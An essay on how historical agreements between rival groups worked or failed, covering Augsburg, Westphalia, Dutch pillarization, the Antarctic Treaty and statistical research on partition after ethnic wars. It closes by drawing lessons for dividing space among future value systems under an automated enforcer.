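Church land caused more trouble. Bishops and abbots ruled large territories, and three of the seven electors were archbishops. If a bishop became Lutheran and kept his lands, Catholics would lose them permanently. The two sides could not agree on a rule, so King Ferdinand, who presided for his brother the emperor, decreed that a bishop who converted must give up his office and income. Many Lutherans denied that this decree bound them. In the early 1580s the archbishop of Cologne converted and tried to keep his territory, which would have given Protestants four of the seven electoral votes. Bavarian and Spanish troops drove him out.

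The Empire's courts and its assembly, the Diet, were supposed to enforce the peace, but both consisted of members of the two confessions. By 1608 religious disputes had paralysed them, and princes were forming armed leagues. The peace lasted 63 years, until the Thirty Years' War broke out in 1618. In 1629 a victorious emperor ordered Protestants to return all the church land they had taken since 1552, which gave Lutheran princes who had stayed out of the war a reason to join it. Estimates of the Empire's population loss in the war range from about 15% to more than a third.

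The war had causes besides the gaps in the peace. It began with a revolt in Bohemia, and Sweden and France joined partly to weaken the emperor. The truce had lasted sixty-three years, a long time for people who each thought the other's teaching endangered souls.

### What changed at Westphalia

The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, kept the Augsburg design and repaired several of its faults. The negotiators needed a baseline date for deciding who owned church property. Protestants wanted to return to 1618, before their losses, while Catholics wanted a date in the late 1620s, after their gains. They settled on 1 January 1624, a date that neither side thought had any moral significance, and each property went to whoever had held it on that day.

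They also added Calvinism to the protected faiths, though they again excluded all others. The treaty text from German History in Documents and Images contains several further changes:

- Subjects who had practised their religion in 1624 could continue, whatever their ruler's faith.
- Other dissenters among the protected faiths could worship at home and send their children to schools of their own confession elsewhere. Guilds, hospitals and graveyards could not turn them away.
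- When the Diet divided along religious lines, the two sides had to reach agreement, and neither could outvote the other.
- Four cities with mixed populations split public offices equally between Catholics and Protestants.
- In the bishopric of Osnabrück, a Catholic bishop and a Protestant prince took turns as ruler.

Accounts differ on how far the treaty protected dissenters. The introduction to the text states that rulers lost the right to make subjects choose between conforming and leaving. The Library of Congress's *The Peace of Westphalia* (2017) says princes could still force their subjects to conform, except those who had practised another faith in 1624. The treaty partly supports both readings, since it grants dissenters liberty of conscience but also sets terms for subjects whose lord orders them to emigrate. In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg expelled about 20,000 Protestants and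 gave those without land eight days to leave.

All the signatories, including France and Sweden, promised to defend the treaty against anyone who broke it. If three years of peaceful efforts failed to resolve a complaint, they were to help the injured party. The religious settlement lasted 155 years, until 1803, when the Empire's secular rulers took over most church territories under pressure from Napoleonic France. By then, Germany was no longer in danger of another general religious war. Better rules probably helped the settlement last, but so did exhaustion and the presence of foreign powers with armies, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

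### Separate institutions in shared towns

Dutch Catholics, orthodox Protestants, socialists and liberals often lived in the same towns, so they could not divide the country by territory. From the late nineteenth century they built separate schools, trade unions, newspapers and clubs, and later separate broadcasters. The Dutch called each group and its institutions a pillar. A Catholic child could attend a Catholic school, join a Catholic football club and grow up to read a Catholic newspaper.

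The central bargain came in 1917. Religious parties wanted the state to fund their schools on the same terms as public ones, while socialists and many liberals wanted all men to have the vote. Parliament amended the constitution to grant both. Each side got what it cared about most, and nobody had to decide whether children should have a religious education.

In *The Politics of Accommodation* (1968), the political scientist Arend Lijphart asked why the Netherlands was so stable when its social groups were so separate. Many political scientists expected democracy to fail where people had few ties outside their own bloc. Lijphart answered that the blocs' leaders understood this danger and worked to avoid it, and that their followers mostly let them. The leaders accepted that some disagreements were permanent, shared out money and posts in proportion to each bloc's size, and negotiated in private.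 They also turned disputes over principle into technical questions, such as how to calculate a subsidy.

People could legally leave their pillar at any time without moving house, but they could lose friends, work or standing in their church if they did. In 1954 the Catholic bishops threatened to withhold the sacraments from Catholics who belonged to the socialist trade union federation. The ordinary Dutch state enforced the arrangement, and all four blocs accepted its courts and took part in its elections.

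The system lasted about fifty years and ended peacefully because people lost interest in it. From the 1960s, church attendance fell, television brought other blocs' ideas into people's homes, and the welfare state replaced much of the pillars' charity. The main Catholic party's share of the vote fell from 32% in 1963 to 18% in 1972. The school bargain survived, and about two-thirds of Dutch primary pupils still attend publicly funded schools run by private bodies, many of them religious.

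Separate institutions could not settle abortion, which needed one law for the whole country. Parliament passed that law by 76 votes to 74 in the lower house in 1980 and by 38 to 37 in the upper house in 1981. The political theorist Brian Barry warned in 1975 against applying the Dutch model to ethnic conflicts. He argued that Catholics and socialists disagreed about how to run the Netherlands, whereas ethnic groups may disagree about whether to share a country at all.

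### Claims that nobody has to give up

By the 1940s seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised nobody's claims and reserved the right to make their own.

These nine countries and three others signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Article IV leaves the question of ownership open through four rules:

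- No country gives up or weakens its claim by signing.
- No country has to recognise another's claim.
- Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can support or undermine a claim.
- No country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

The third rule does the most to prevent a race. A new base may still bring prestige or scientific results, but it does not improve its owner's legal position, and a country that builds nothing loses no rights. Countries therefore have less reason to hurry to build.

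The treaty also bans military bases and nuclear explosions. Its decision-making members act by consensus, and each may inspect any station at any time. No police force enforces the treaty, and members can withdraw. Even so, it has held since it came into force in 1961. Britain and Argentina both remained members when they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, and did not extend the war to Antarctica.

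The argument over whether to mine Antarctica or preserve it is closer to a value dispute than the argument over ownership, which is about who has a right to the land rather than what is good. In 1988 governments negotiated a convention to regulate mining, but Australia and France refused to ratify it, and in 1991 the treaty's members agreed to ban mining instead. From 2048, any of the decision-making members can call a conference to review the ban. Nobody could yet have made much money from Antarctic minerals, so the treaty has never had to restrain a country with a great deal to gain by breaking it.

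### Does separating enemies keep the peace?

All these agreements let enemies go on living under some common authority. In 1996 the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann argued that this is rarely possible after an ethnic civil war. War hardens people's identities, and fighters can often recognise an enemy by name, language or religion. Each group arms to protect itself, which frightens the others. Where the groups live among one another, isolated villages are hard to defend, so whoever attacks first has an advantage. Kaufmann concluded that such a war cannot end until the groups live in "defensible, mostly homogeneous regions". Of the 27 ethnic civil wars he counted that had ended since 1944, only eight ended in an agreement that did not partition the country.

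*Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War* (Sambanis, 2000) covers 125 civil wars since 1944, each with more than 1,000 deaths. It counts 21 partitions, defined as outcomes that changed both borders and where people lived. They include new countries, such as Bangladesh, and breakaway regions that few or no other countries recognised, such as Northern Cyprus. This count shows how the wars ended, but not whether they started again.

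| Within two years | 21 partitions | 104 other cases |
|---|---|---|
| War resumed or had not ended | 5 (24%) | 27 (26%) |
| Some violence, including war | 10 (48%) | 56 (54%) |

The difference in rates of war is negligible and depends on eight wars that were still going on when Sambanis wrote. None had led to partition, and he counted them all as failures. Without them, 19 of the 96 remaining cases without partition failed, or 20%, which is slightly lower than the rate for partitions. He reports that leaving them out did not change his statistical results. After he controlled for deaths, displacement, how the war ended and other factors, partition still had no clear effect on whether war returned.

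Chapman and Roeder (2007), in *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism*, objected that this definition combined very different arrangements. They distinguished full partition, which creates a new sovereign state, from de facto separation, where a ceasefire leaves rebels in control of a region, and from regional autonomy and unitary government. In their theory, full partition ends the argument over who governs the region, while autonomy gives regional leaders schools and offices they can use to build support for independence, even though the central government still claims the territory.

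One reanalysis of 72 ethnic wars from Sambanis's data measured whether the parties avoided renewed violence for two years. *Academe says "no" to partition* (2018), a blog post on the debate, gives the failure rates as 14% for full partition, 50% for de facto separation, 63% for unitary government and 67% for autonomy. The 14% figure comes from only seven full partitions, one of which failed.

### How the coding changes the answer

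With so few partitions, one disputed case can alter the result. Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in 1991 and won international recognition by early 1992. Serbs in the Krajina region fought to leave Croatia, and the Croatian army defeated them in 1995. Chapman and Roeder date the partition to 1995, after which peace held. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl, in *What's in a Line?* (2009), date it to 1991, so it counts as one that failed almost at once. That change raises the failure rate from one in seven to two in seven.

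The two-year limit also affects the count. Eritrea became independent from Ethiopia in 1993 and fought a large war with it from 1998 to 2000. The separation counts as a success under the two-year limit, but a ten-year limit would make it a failure, bringing the total to three failures out of seven.

Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl reproduced Chapman and Roeder's main result exactly, then changed one analytical choice at a time. In the table below, a positive effect means partition is associated with peace. A z-score above about 2 meets the usual standard for statistical significance.

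| Version of the test | Wars | Estimated effect | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 | 2.43 | 2.73 |
| Only a return to full war counts as failure | 72 | 1.35 | 1.42 |
| Only wars over self-determination | 39 | 1.65 | 1.55 |
| Croatia's partition moved to 1991 | 72 | 1.37 | 2.05 |

The third version matters because Chapman and Roeder's theory is about groups that want their own state, but nearly half the wars in their sample were about something else. Even in the original version, the effects of full partition and de facto separation did not differ significantly.

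They then ran their own analysis of 145 civil wars from 1945 to 1999, using a strict list of 12 partitions and a looser list of 22. They counted a partition as a failure if the two new countries went to war with each other or if new groups started a war soon after the first one ended. Otherwise, they argue, a partition could look successful just because it had turned a civil war into an international one. Partition had no significant effect on whether war returned. The only hint of a benefit was an unstable reduction in smaller-scale violence after ethnic wars.

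A simple comparison could also make partition look worse than it is, because partition has been more common after very bloody wars, which are more likely to resume anyway. To reduce this bias, Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl matched partitioned countries with similar ones that stayed together. They estimated that the strict partitions lowered the chance of peace by 33 percentage points, a result just short of statistical significance. But some of the matches were poor, and matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences. Peace in Cyprus since 1974 may be due more to Turkey's army than to the dividing line.

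A dozen cases are too few to show that partition has no effect. But they undermine Kaufmann's stronger claim that only partition works, since South Africa and Guatemala ended civil wars without it. Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) finds that the outcome of civil war peace talks depends mainly on outside enforcement. Between 1940 and 1990, talks always succeeded if a third party agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed otherwise.

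Partition can also affect people elsewhere. Fearon's *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order* (2004) argues that if major powers support partition only after enough violence, they encourage other groups to start violent campaigns. Kosovo's rebels, for example, may have been more willing to fight after seeing Croatia and Bosnia win recognition. Sambanis cites earlier research suggesting that such effects rarely cross borders, so the size of this danger is uncertain.

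### Moving people to fit a border

Supporters of partition can reply that most partitions were incomplete. Carter Johnson's *Partitioning to Peace* (2008) found that where partition fully separated the groups, neither war nor lesser violence returned for at least five years. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl object that he compared partitions only with other partitions. They add that in Cyprus, fighting between Greeks and Turks almost stopped after an incomplete separation in 1964, until a coup backed by Greece and a Turkish invasion restarted it ten years later. Even if Johnson is right, full separation usually requires millions of people to move.

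The partition of British India in 1947 shows how dividing territory can displace people. The British lawyer Cyril Radcliffe had about five weeks to draw the borders between India and Pakistan through Punjab and Bengal, and officials published them two days after independence. Muslims fled towards Pakistan, and Hindus and Sikhs towards India. Most estimates of the number displaced fall between 12 and 18 million.

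Estimates of the dead range from about 200,000 to 2 million, and many historians put the figure between 500,000 and 1 million. Penderel Moon, a British official who served in the region, made the lowest estimate. Prashant Bharadwaj, Asim Khwaja and Atif Mian compared the 1931 and 1951 censuses and found that about 3.4 million more people had left their homes than had arrived anywhere. That gap includes census errors as well as deaths, so it is not a death toll.

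Men on both sides also abducted women, perhaps 75,000 in all. The two governments later agreed to return them to their families, and officials sent some back against their will, giving them no say in which country they belonged to.

The violence began before anyone drew the border. Thousands died in Calcutta in August 1946, and massacres followed in Punjab in March 1947. Defenders of partition can therefore argue that a united India might have suffered a longer civil war. Nobody can test this, but a slower transfer of power with more troops to protect refugees would probably have saved many lives.

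The border also did not separate the groups completely. About 35 million Muslims remained in India, and India and Pakistan have fought repeatedly, mostly over Kashmir. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl trace insurgencies in north-east India partly to refugees who settled on the land of people who had no part in the original dispute. Although most people in both parts of Pakistan were Muslim, a conflict over language and power led to another war in 1971, after which Bangladesh became independent.

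### What carries over to space

Dividing empty galaxies would not drive anyone from their homes, so the death toll from India's partition and the statistics on civil wars are weak evidence against such a plan. Antarctica is a closer comparison. It has a large sector that no country claims, and the Antarctic Treaty prevented a scramble for it. The signatories agreed before anyone knew how to profit from the land, which supports negotiating over space before probes are ready to leave. But once people can use a galaxy, whoever breaks the agreement may gain far more than any country could have gained from Antarctica.

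Growth might have eased some of these disputes. German princes were competing for a fixed number of bishoprics, whereas negotiators with thousands of galaxies to share could more easily compensate the loser. But they could not compensate people for losing temple sites and other sacred goods that they refuse to exchange, or offices such as those of the seven electors, whose value lay in control over everyone else.

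The Peace of Augsburg shows the risk of an agreement that lists its parties. Its negotiators knew of other faiths, including Calvinism, but left them out, and within a decade a powerful prince had become Calvinist. An agreement over space would have to last far longer, and new value systems or new kinds of minds are much more likely to appear in a million years than in ten. The agreement could include a procedure for admitting them, but existing members might have to give up resources each time they used it.

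Automated enforcement would not depend on divided courts or on the members' goodwill. A reliable nightwatchman could have stopped the archbishop of Cologne from keeping his lands and the emperor from taking back church property in 1629. It would also have solved the commitment problem that made each confession fear the other's growing strength.

The same enforcer could have kept Augsburg's mistakes in place. A nightwatchman that enforced the terms of 1555 exactly would have prevented the Thirty Years' War, but it would also have left Calvinists without legal protection for as long as it ran, unless both original parties had agreed to change the terms. Calvinists gained that protection in 1648 partly because they and their allies had fought for it. Similarly, Dutch pillarization faded because nothing forced people to stay loyal to their blocs.
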